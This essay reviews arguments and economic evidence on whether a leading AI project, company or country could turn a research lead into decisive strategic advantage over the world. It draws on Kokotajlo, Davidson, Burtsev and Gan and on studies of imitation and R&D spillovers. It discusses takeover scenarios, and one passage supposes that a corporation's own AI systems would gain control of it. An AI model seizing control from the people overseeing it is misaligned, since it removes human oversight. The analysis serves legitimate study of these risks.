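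Yudkowsky's paper describes two extremes. In the local one, a few secretive projects build incompatible systems, and the first to find a crucial trick turns a seven-day lead into an enormous one. In the global one, there are many similar AIs, and an innovation is worth far more to its owner when sold to all of them than when kept for private use. Yudkowsky leans towards the local extreme, mostly because he expects the returns on self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh everything else. He gives the example, which he admits is too extreme to be plausible, of a trick that delivers superintelligence five seconds after its discovery. Nobody else would happen to find it in the same five seconds, and the finder would have no reason to sell it. He also grants that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and says this moved him somewhat towards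 Hanson's view.

Both extremes could go badly for people. In the global one, improvements would spread freely between machines and keep AIs competing with each other, but humans would still be left behind because their brains can't install the improvements.

### A lead of 0.3 to 3 years

Many people who reject the idea of a sudden AI takeoff expect a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster and with many projects taking part. They usually conclude that nobody will get far enough ahead to dominate. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) accepts their premise but disputes this conclusion.

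Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. New types of warship had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating everyone in 1910 combined. No country ever had a thirty-year lead over all the others, so the great powers kept one another in check. But if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years' worth of it would take 0.3 to 3 years, and a lead of that length might be decisive.

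A project could get such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use every public innovation plus its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations can therefore use the most overall, so it makes discoveries slightly faster than the project in second place, and the gap between them grows.

Kokotajlo also gave reasons to expect the hoard to stay private for long enough. Leaks depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up by a factor of 10 to 100. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors had already let AI companies such as DeepMind go for years without a profit. He expected rivals to find it harder to pool their research against the leader than to organise a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few talented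 people talking face to face. If they succeeded, their coalition might itself gain the decisive lead.

He put the chance that a single project could take over the world, if it chose to, at 30% or more. In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the leader's advantage narrows from a year to six months about halfway through. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, which might fall short of the 30 years he requires unless progress had sped up further.

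### Idea leads and clock-time leads

By early 2021 Kokotajlo had withdrawn a key step of the argument. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. When everybody's research speeds up, an idea lead of a given size takes less time to close.

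Suppose the leader has hoarded 300 ideas. A follower that gains 100 ideas a year is three years behind. If research becomes ten times faster and the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to hoard 3,000 ideas.

Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating down the ramp to a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the highway. This represents the case where every project hoards all its ideas. If 90% of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally, the distance between them grows only a little, and the time between them shrinks a lot. The wind represents public research, where most projects get most of their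 ideas.

Faster growth shrinks the leader's clock-time lead, but in Kokotajlo's argument it also shrinks the lead needed for domination, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose the Industrial Revolution produced 100 ideas a year, so that the thirty-year lead needed then was 3,000 ideas. At ten times that pace the required lead is three years, and at a hundred times it is 0.3 years, but both still amount to 3,000 ideas. A leader that starts 300 ideas ahead therefore has a tenth of the lead it needs at any pace. When a reader suggested that the power to dominate might depend on the idea lead, Kokotajlo replied that there was probably a better model along those lines.

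On this reckoning, what matters is how quickly the leader can add to its hoard. Suppose that the world finds 1,000 ideas a year, that the leader finds 10% of them and keeps them secret, and that everyone else publishes. The hoard grows by 100 a year and needs 27 years to go from 300 to 3,000. A leader responsible for 30% of the discoveries needs nine years. If the world finds 10,000 ideas a year, the same 30% is enough in about eleven months. (All these figures are invented.)

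Kokotajlo still thinks that a corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if about 30% of the strategically relevant research took place inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also still holds that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that technology projects quite often have leads of that length. But he no longer expects such a lead to last. In his model, whether it lasts depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret research and how much from discoveries that everyone can use.

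Kokotajlo also says that he had in mind a corporation using advanced technology to gain control of the government through lobbying and activism, rather than one fighting a war against the United States. The corporation's own AI systems would probably have gained control of it first. Christiano, whose picture of the transition Kokotajlo had borrowed, agrees that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that anything as small as a company could. In replies to comments, Kokotajlo adds that leaks and spying will probably speed up less than research does. This makes a decisive lead more likely than in the past, though he isn't sure that it outweighs the automatic shrinking.

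### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, asks whether the country ahead in AI could come to dominate simply by growing, without attacking anyone. With ordinary exponential growth it could not, because an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Davidson expects this to change once machines can do all cognitive and physical work. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists expect no great acceleration.

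In the essay's simplest model, each country's output follows the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. With *k* = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, the results are:

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
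|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

At time 50 the leader's output becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe the period before some physical limit takes over. As with the two cars without the wind, the follower's lag in time stays constant, even while its share of total output falls from a third to a fiftieth. The follower reaches an output of 2 at time 50 and 4 at time 75, in each case 50 units of time after the leader.

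All this depends on growth accelerating. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), technology accelerates by itself only if a 1% increase in the stock of ideas raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%, with research labour held constant. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1%. The corresponding figure in Davidson's equation is 2%, since doubling output quadruples the amount added to it in each period. If it were 0.5%, so that each economy added the square root of its output per period, the leader's share would fall from 67% to about 53% by time 10, even if the follower copied nothing. Davidson argues for a higher figure because output could buy labour, which the historical estimates hold fixed.

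### Trade, copying and the other objections

The equation treats each country as self-contained, but countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If it tried to grow on its own, the countries producing the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks this is achievable. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Multiplying today's ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, 1 to 3, by eight gives 8 to 3, or a 73% share.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

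However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on work done in many countries, and America would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about making the machines that print them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and the loss might not matter for long if the economy was already doubling every few weeks or months. In the numerical example, a cut of this size at the start would delay the leader's explosive growth by 100 units of time, but at time 49 it would cause a delay of only two. Waiting to cut off trade would therefore shorten the delay, but it would also give everyone else longer to copy the leader.

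Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that rivals can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to build, because it included a graph of how performance rose with the amount of computing used to answer a question. Rivals can also distill any model whose owner sells access to it, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

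Selling advice from advanced AI to foreign companies might be its most lucrative use, and might spread the technology even faster. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would compete to advise them. An American AI might end up teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made American companies richer. Davidson wonders whether American firms could keep control another way, perhaps by buying the foreign factories or by instructing their AIs not to help anyone copy the technology.

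In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter expects diffusion to matter much less. Taking a new product apart and learning to make it might take about as long as it does now, while everything else speeds up. Spying could also become harder once only AI systems hold the sensitive knowledge. The first point is strong if the lag stays constant. A follower that is always two years behind is less than 5% poorer than the leader if output doubles every thirty years. It has a quarter of the leader's output if output doubles every year, and about one seventeen-millionth if output doubles every month. But the argument applies to rivals who must work out a technology from the finished product, not to the German factory, whose owners have paid the leader's own AI to teach them.

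The last objection is that forming one bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then prevents 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government that can stop half of its economy from splitting off. His reply assumes that the government stays united.

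He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion, and he doesn't know whether it would make that effort. Competing companies at home would resist, as would citizens who did not want to impoverish friendly democracies. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their current export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. The most likely winner in this account is therefore an alliance containing several governments and probably several competing AI companies.

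### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

Even an enormous economic lead could be temporary. If technology has a ceiling, the leader will eventually reach it and slow down, and the others will catch up. But a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep its advantage after everyone had the same technology, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

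Davidson separates two versions of this argument. In the weaker version, each country claims space resources in proportion to its economy. A country with 90% of world output would take 90% of the solar system, which would make its share permanent rather than increase it. The stronger version depends on an advantage to moving first, which would let a country with 60% of output take more than 90% of the resources. He leaves open whether claiming space would offer such an advantage. If other countries saw this coming, they would have strong reason to resist unless the leader could convincingly promise to leave them alone.

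Even under the weaker version, diffusion has to happen before the leader claims the resources, because followers can't copy energy that the leader already controls. Followers who copy everything within ten years lose nothing permanent if the leader spends that time making better robots, but they lose almost everything if it spends that time occupying the solar system.

### One company against everyone else

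In an appendix to the essay, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. Being first to automate its own research might give it a temporary lead, which it could extend by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. But production also needs machines and buildings, and the world has about $400 trillion worth of them, far more than any company could buy.

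The company would have to grow its own before the monopoly ended. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine more months. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else's $400 trillion. Eight doublings would have given only $256 trillion. The calculation is very sensitive to the speed of doubling. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after machines could match human abilities, and at that rate the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime.

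He originally thought it plausible but unlikely that a company could manage this. In a later edit, he calls it more plausible because the AI doing the building would be much more capable after a period of software improving itself. The model represents diffusion as the nine months before another company automates its own research and gets a comparable number of chips. A company is better coordinated than a country and could more easily refuse trades that would help its rivals. But its own government would have strong military reasons to intervene, and the company would also have to prevent that.

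### Models from 2026

In the models so far, secrecy helps the leader. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how it could also slow the leader down. The paper borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, in which a disease spreads if each case causes more than one further case. Here the number that matters is

R = χa/σ,

where *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain which survives the process of building the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, small improvements are amplified from one generation of AI to the next. If it is below 1, their effects fade. Money and chips can make progress faster without changing R.

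With several laboratories, each improvement also raises productivity at the others, so the field as a whole can be above 1 when no single laboratory is. If two laboratories are identical and there are no delays, each improvement might have a strength of 0.7 in the laboratory that made it and 0.5 in the other. Improvements common to both are then amplified, because 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, which is above 1, while the difference between the laboratories fades, because 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is below 1. Progress takes off for both, and whichever was ahead loses its lead. If the laboratories stop all sharing, the lead fades more slowly, at 0.7, but there is no takeoff to make it decisive. A lead widens by itself only if an improvement's effect at home exceeds its effect on the rival by more than 1, as it would with strengths of 1.3 and 0.1.

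These strengths are invented, but the condition follows from Burtsev's equations and summarizes the old dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky expected the first number to be large and the second to be small, while Hanson expected no laboratory to achieve much without the others.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models what happens if the leader pauses. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6% in the main case. The follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. It takes twelve months to catch up because there is less to copy as the gap closes, so it relies more on its own weaker research. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would take 4.4 months.

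Gan inferred the 81% rather than measuring it. It is the value at which the model reproduces the six months and the twelve months in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If diffusion were weaker, the same follower would take longer than twelve months.

The equation also applies to a leader that does not pause. Suppose the leader advances at a steady pace while the follower only copies. The gap widens until the 10.6% of it that the follower closes each month equals the leader's monthly progress, which happens when the follower is about 9.4 months behind (1 divided by 0.106). After that the gap stays the same. If the leader halved the rate of diffusion, the follower would settle about nineteen months behind. Any research by the follower would narrow the gap.

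## Evidence from firms on how fast advantages are copied

All the growth models depend on how quickly followers copy a leader, a rate the modelers mostly guessed or inferred. Economists have measured it in ordinary industries for decades. They have asked companies what copying costs, timed the arrival of competitors in new markets and estimated how much one company's research helps others. None of these companies had anything like a decisive strategic advantage, so the evidence bears on the lead claim only indirectly. But nearly all wanted to keep the advantages they had, and many had patents and secrets to help.

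### What copying costs

In 1981, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Schwartz and Wagner made the first attempt to measure the cost of copying. Mansfield summarises the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The team chose 48 recent products, more or less at random, from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firms supplied detailed estimates of the cost and time imitation would take. The cost included everything from applied research to factory equipment and the start of marketing, and inventing around any patent. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research to when its product went on sale.

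On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long, but for about half the products the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience with similar products. Patents don't disclose such know-how, and outsiders can't easily get it.

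So imitators had an advantage, but a smaller one than "free-riding" suggests. If a leader spends $10 billion on a product, a follower with the average cost ratio would still need $6.5 billion. Few organisations can spend that much, so the leader would have few potential imitators.

Patents gave less protection than many people assume. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. According to the firms, a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and by about 30% for prescription drugs, which a rival can often analyse and start making quite cheaply. The firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. In two cases a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish what it was keeping secret.

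Rivals also need to know what to copy. Mansfield later surveyed 100 American firms on how fast such information leaks. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something, and within about a year they knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

Put together, these figures allow a rough estimate of a leader's head start. Suppose a product takes five years to develop. A rival that studies it for a year after its launch, and then copies it in 70% of the original time, arrives four and a half years after the leader. A rival that starts work 18 months into the project, on hearing of the decision to develop it, needs another 42 months and finishes at the same time as the leader. (This assumes that the decision comes at the start of the five years and that the rival works just as fast without a finished product to study, which is generous.)

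In Gan's model of a pause, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. The 60% figure implies a slower rate. If imitators copy 60% of products within four years at a steady rate, they copy about 1.9% of the remaining products each month. A follower that only copied, and closed its gap at that rate, would settle about 53 months behind the leader, compared with 9.4 months at Gan's rate. The comparison is loose, because a share of products isn't the same as a share of a technological gap, and an AI company can copy a training method without building a chemical plant. But anyone who expects AI followers to stay within a few months of the leader expects much faster copying than Mansfield found.

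Faster research would not shorten all of these delays equally. Suppose AI speeds up both invention and imitation tenfold, but information still takes a year to leak. The five-year project then takes six months and copying it takes about four, so the rival arrives some 16 months after the leader. That lead is much shorter than four and a half years, but it gives the leader time for two or three more projects, when before it didn't have time for one. If leaks also became ten times faster, the leader would again have time for less than one project. The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether spying speeds up as much as research, and Kokotajlo points out that it may not. Mansfield's surveys covered leaks among human managers and engineers, so they can't show how fast secrets would leak among machines.

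### The shrinking delay before rivals enter

Copying seems to have become faster over the twentieth century. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between the commercial launch of 46 major product innovations in the United States and the first entry of later competitors. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the fall to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, which reduced the first mover's cost advantage, and some of it to the growth of markets. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a survey of research on early entry, also concludes that rivals now seem to respond more quickly, with imitations and with substitutes that do the same job in another way.

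Kokotajlo thought that a lead of about thirty years, at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, might be enough to dominate the world. A typical first mover in 1900 had its market to itself for about that long. By the 1970s, that time had fallen to about a ninth of Kokotajlo's thirty years. But first movers in both periods were ahead in only one product, not in everything, and they bought their steel, electricity and lorries from the same suppliers as everyone else.

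The first rival's arrival also doesn't show that the leader has lost its lead, because the newcomer might sell a poor copy to a few customers for years. A sample of this kind can easily miss the most durable monopolies, since a product that no competitor ever copied would have no delay to measure.

It isn't always clear which firm was first. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* points out that one firm may be first with a technology, another first to sell a product based on it, and a third first to develop the market. Similarly, one AI laboratory may discover a method and another may be the first to make money from it.

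### Who gains from research

Even a company that stays ahead loses much of the value of its discoveries to others. Bryan and Williams explain why in *Innovation*, their survey of the economics of the subject. An idea is expensive to find but costs nothing to reuse, patents can't cover everything an invention inspires, and trained employees leave for other firms. Economists use the term "spillovers" for the benefits that go to people who didn't pay for the research.

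Economists measure them by comparing the private return on research, which goes to the firm that paid for it, with the social return, which goes to everybody, including that firm. Mansfield's group did this for 17 industrial innovations, most of them fairly routine. They added up the resources each innovation saved and the value of the extra goods people could buy, and allowed for its effects on the products it displaced. The National Science Foundation then commissioned two consulting firms to do the same for 20 innovations each. A more recent study estimates both returns from the accounts and patents of nearly two thousand companies.

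| Study | Sample | Social return | Private return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield's group | 17 innovations | 56% | 25% |
| Nathan Associates | 20 innovations | 70% | 36% |
| Foster Associates | 20 innovations | 99% | 24% |
| Lucking and colleagues | 1,985 US firms | 58% | 14% |

The first three rows give medians for whole innovations, and the last gives the return on a little additional research. In all four, the innovator received no more than about half of the total return.

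These gaps don't measure how fast rivals catch up, because much of the social return in the first three studies goes to customers, who get a better or cheaper product. A monopolist whose technology nobody could copy might still leave its customers with most of the benefit without coming any closer to losing its monopoly.

The newest study in the table comes closer to the question because it separates two effects that one company's research can have on another. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) followed listed American companies from 1980 to 2015, extending work that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen published in 2013. When a company does more research, others that use similar technology may learn from that research, and others that sell similar products may lose customers to the company, an effect known as business stealing. To tell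 these effects apart, the economists measured how close each pair of companies was in technology and, separately, in the markets where they sold.

Technological closeness depends on the kinds of patents each company holds. If **T**ᵢ lists the shares of company *i*'s patents that fall into each technical class, then the closeness of companies *i* and *j* is

closeness = (**T**ᵢ · **T**ⱼ) / (|**T**ᵢ| |**T**ⱼ|),

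which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with nothing in common. Suppose company A has 80% of its patents in chips and 20% in software, B has 60% and 40%, and C has only software patents. The closeness of A and B is 0.94, and that of A and C is 0.24. A dollar of A's research therefore adds 94 cents to the pool of knowledge from which B might learn, but only 24 cents to C's. The researchers then tested whether companies with larger pools had higher productivity, more patents and higher market values.

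A boom in demand for chips could raise research and productivity at all chip companies at once, which would look like a spillover. To check for this, the economists used differences in state and federal tax credits, which change the cost of research without changing demand for the product. They found that a company's research brought large benefits to companies working on similar technologies and smaller losses to competitors in the same markets. The benefits were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, with a temporary rise during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004. An earlier version of the study, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, reported that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about three to about four.

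A more recent review, Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It cites estimates that each pound spent on research and development produces £5 to £20 of social value, mainly because of spillovers. The wide range suggests that nobody knows the figure very precisely.

The most useful result for the lead claim is probably that spillovers have not declined. Large companies had become richer by 2015 and, according to some critics, better at defending their intellectual property, yet companies working on similar technology still learned as much from them as in 1985. The implication for a direct rival is less clear. Two leading AI developers are close in both technology and markets, so each learns from the other's research but also loses customers because of it. On average the learning is worth more than the lost business, but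 that average includes many pairs of companies that share a technology without competing, so a lagging rival could learn a great deal from the leader and still go bankrupt.

### Learning in chip factories

Companies also learn by making things, and this knowledge is harder to copy than a product's design. Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992, using quarterly firm-level data. They estimated that a firm's costs fell by an average of 20% each time its accumulated experience doubled, and that it learned three times as much from each additional chip it made as from each one a rival made.

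The largest producer's advantage is limited because a firm's rivals together usually make many more chips than it does. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips, of which firm A made 20 million and firm B made 10 million. If a firm learns a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, A has the equivalent of 20 + 80/3 = 46.7 million chips of experience, and B has 10 + 90/3 = 40 million. A has made twice as many chips as B but has only 17% more experience. At a learning rate of 20%, A's costs are about 5% lower than B's, whereas they would be 20% lower if nothing spilled over.

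A firm that had made 60 million of the 100 million chips would have a larger advantage, with costs about 18% below B's, compared with 44% if nothing spilled over. Spillovers therefore remove more than half of even a dominant producer's cost advantage, but an 18% difference could still drive a small rival out of the market.

We can also use the 3-to-1 ratio in Burtsev's model of AI laboratories that learn from each other's improvements. Suppose an improvement has strength *a* in the laboratory that made it and *a*/3 in the only other one. Progress takes off for both when *a* + *a*/3 exceeds 1, so *a* must be above 0.75. The leader pulls away only when *a* − *a*/3 exceeds 1, so *a* must be above 1.5. Between these values, both laboratories take off and the gap closes. There is no particular reason to think AI research would leak in the same proportion as chip-making, but the example shows that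 a leader can keep most of what it learns without pulling away.

Companies can also pool what they learn. In 1987, fourteen leading American chip-makers formed a research consortium called Sematech. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, argue that joint ventures like this make sense because most production knowledge stays inside the firm that acquires it. If it all leaked, nobody would need a joint venture to get it. The consortium is some evidence against Kokotajlo's expectation that rivals would find it hard to combine their research against a leader, although its members had years to organise it.

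Some knowledge is hard to transfer even within a company. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that engineers who develop a new process learn things that apply only where they developed it, so the company effectively loses that knowledge when it moves the process elsewhere. It also finds that learning came from deliberate efforts to raise the share of working chips, not simply from making more chips. A follower that wants to catch up must therefore make such efforts itself, even if it already knows the process.

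### How long superior performance lasts

If rivals copy advantages quickly, unusually successful companies should not stay unusual for long. *Sustained competitive advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) studied 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. Only a very small minority performed better than the rest, and they very rarely did so for long. Their later study of two large samples, *Schumpeter's ghost*, found that advantages had become significantly harder to sustain over time, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter had expected.

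INSEAD's *Why some companies are more profitable for years longer than their competitors* (2018) describes a model that the researcher Wibbens built with data on 4,000 American firms over three decades. In this model a competitive advantage lasts 18 years on average, whereas the usual estimate had been about five. If a leader's chance of losing its advantage is the same every year, about 14% of leaders still have it after ten years when the average is five years, and about 57% when the average is 18.

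Wibbens gets the longer figure by including what he calls higher-order resources, such as a company's skill at planning, buying other firms and innovating. A rival can copy this year's product without acquiring the organisation that will produce next year's. The leader then keeps replacing the advantages it loses.

That seems to be the best argument from business research for a lasting AI lead. An AI system that speeds up its owner's research is a higher-order resource in this sense, and a follower that copied each of the leader's products would still be copying the last one when the next appeared. But 18 years is an average over companies that eventually lost their advantage or that the model predicts will lose it. A company can also be more profitable than its competitors for decades without being able to control any of them.

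### Signs that copying has slowed

The strongest evidence against rapid diffusion comes from changes in the American economy since about 1980. *Diffusion* (Bryan 2024), a set of lecture slides, lists ten trends collected by the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates. Sales, for example, have become concentrated in fewer firms. Prices have risen relative to costs, and profits have taken a larger share of national income and wages a smaller one. The productivity gap between leading firms and laggards has widened. Fewer new firms enter, and young firms account for less of the economy.

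Slower copying could explain several of these trends at once. Akcigit and Ates built a model in which companies compete to innovate, and each laggard has some chance of catching up with its leader in any period. They fitted it to the American economy of 1980 and then changed one feature at a time, including the chance of catching up, to see which changes reproduced the trends. In an invented example, a laggard with a 20% chance of catching up each year waits five years on average, and one with a 5% chance waits twenty. When catching up takes longer, leaders face less pressure and can charge more, and newcomers are less likely to displace them.

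The reasons copying might have slowed are less certain. Bryan notes that the top firms now hold a larger share of patents and employ a larger share of the most skilled people. Both would make it harder for lagging firms to copy the leaders, because patents block legal copying and the top firms keep staff who might otherwise have taken their knowledge to rivals.

The gap between leading firms and their followers could also be widening because being the best is more profitable than before, even if followers copy as fast as ever. Economists use the term superstar firms for a few highly productive companies that take a growing share of their markets. If customers can compare sellers more easily, a slightly better product can win a much larger share of sales than it used to. If most of a product's cost is in the software behind it, the firm with the most customers also has the lowest cost per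 customer. The economist James Bessen, whom Bryan cites, argues that the American firms gaining market share are highly productive and innovative, so their large profits may partly be a return on earlier investment.

These trends seem to conflict with the finding that research spillovers have not declined, but both could be right because they concern different companies. Lucking and colleagues studied listed companies that hold patents, most of which do research. The laggards in the American productivity figures include many firms that do none. Knowledge might flow among a few hundred research-heavy companies as easily as it did in 1985, while thousands of others fall further behind them.

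If so, the widening gap is weaker evidence for a single winner than it looks. An industry in which five companies are equally productive and five hundred others are half as productive would be highly concentrated and have a wide gap between the frontier and the rest, but no single company would lead. The lead claim depends on the distance between the first company and the second, which none of the ten trends measures. Concentration may still help a leader a little, because it is easier to overtake, buy or suppress four rivals than forty.

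Large gaps between firms are also not new. In earlier studies, Mansfield found that it usually took more than ten years for all the major American coal, steel, railway and brewing companies to start using an important new technique. He did find that firms that started late then switched from the old technique faster than the early ones had. Bryan, citing work by Chad Syverson, reports that in a typical industry a firm at the 90th percentile of productivity is almost twice as productive as one at the 10th. These differences can last without any misconduct by the leaders.

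### What speeds copying and what slows it

Knowledge spreads fastest when people can write it down or work it out from the product. A chemist can often find out what is in a new drug by analysing a pill, which is why drug companies rely on patents more than most firms do. Staff who change jobs carry knowledge that nobody has written down. Followers also copy faster if they do their own research, because they can then understand and adapt what the leader has done. Mansfield found this pattern among companies and countries, and concluded that part of the purpose of research is to respond quickly to rivals.

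Competitive pressure also helps firms catch up. When cheap Brazilian ore threatened American and Canadian iron mines, the mines adopted new working practices and labour contracts and doubled their productivity. Most of the obstacles had been in their own organisations, and the mines overcame them once their survival was at stake. Those behind in a race for control of AI would presumably feel at least as much pressure.

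Tacit skill, which people learn by practice and struggle to explain, spreads slowly. In one 1970s study of multinational companies setting up production at new plants, transferring knowledge accounted for about 20% of the cost, even though the companies were teaching their own people and had no reason to hold anything back. Personal contact matters even in medicine, where results are public. Patients were 36% more likely to receive a cancer drug in the two years after its approval if a scientist in their region had led its trials.

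Workers sometimes obstruct a new method because it leaves them worse off. Researchers in Pakistan offered football makers a way to cut material that wasted less of it. The cutters were paid a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing from saving material, and learning the method slowed them down. The factories did not adopt it. Other inventions are of little use until related machinery is developed. One early tractor design did not spread to farms in the American Midwest until more versatile tractors and suitable machinery for corn and cotton existed. A firm may also wait because next year's version will be cheaper or better understood.

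Scale and network effects can protect a leader even when rivals know its methods. When a product has high fixed costs, the firm that sells the most has the lowest cost per unit. A network effect makes a product more useful as more people use it, so customers have less reason to switch to a smaller rival, even if its product is identical. Network effects can also speed up diffusion. American manufacturers were more likely to print barcodes on their goods once other suppliers of the same shops had done so. Mansfield also lists well-known brands as a barrier, and notes that industries whose products are easy and cheap to imitate tend to be less concentrated. The data for this finding were limited, but it suggests that ease of copying affects whether a few firms dominate.

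AI companies have some features that speed copying and others that slow it. Their researchers change employers, anyone can buy their products, and rivals can learn from a model's answers through distillation. But the most advanced models need enormous amounts of computing, and companies can keep their training methods private. AI also differs from every industry in these studies because a trained model contains its own skill. Someone who steals a model's parameters gets nearly everything the model can do, given the computers to run it, while someone who steals a chip factory's manuals still lacks its engineers. A single leak is therefore far more damaging than in chip-making, which might lead companies and governments to guard parameters far more closely than any manufacturer has guarded a manual.

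Several of the usual frictions would also weaken if AI systems did the copying. AI systems would not obstruct a new method to protect their wages, and one that had learned the method could pass the skill to all of its copies. New methods would then spread far faster within a company. Copying from other companies would speed up only for those that already had capable AI systems and enough chips, so the second-placed developer might follow the leader more closely while everyone else fell further behind.

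### A firm able to coerce its rivals

All of this evidence comes from companies under a government. A company with a four-year lead in dyes or memory chips could cut its prices, sue its competitors or try to buy them. It could not close their factories by force, and they were free to spend those four years copying it. Bostrom's leader would use its advantage to stop others from catching up. If a leader could do that, we could learn from the average time unhindered imitation takes only how long the leader had to act.

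How economists choose their samples makes this limitation worse. Lucking and colleagues left out companies whose sales and employment jumped suddenly, since this often indicates a merger. That is sensible for measuring spillovers, but it excludes many of the companies that bought rivals on a large scale, and buying a rival is the main lawful way to end its independence. A study of how long profits last similarly describes companies that courts and competition authorities could restrain. An AI company powerful enough to ignore or control those institutions would no longer belong to the population the economists sampled.

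The law also protects leaders, so its absence would hurt them in some ways. Mansfield's team counted only legal imitation, and imitators in their study had to pay to invent around patents. Rivals who feared permanent subjection would have far less reason to respect patents, contracts or trade secrets. They might steal the leader's models, hire its staff at any price or ask their own governments to intervene. Firm data therefore probably understate how hard a leader would try to keep its position and how hard others would try to take it.

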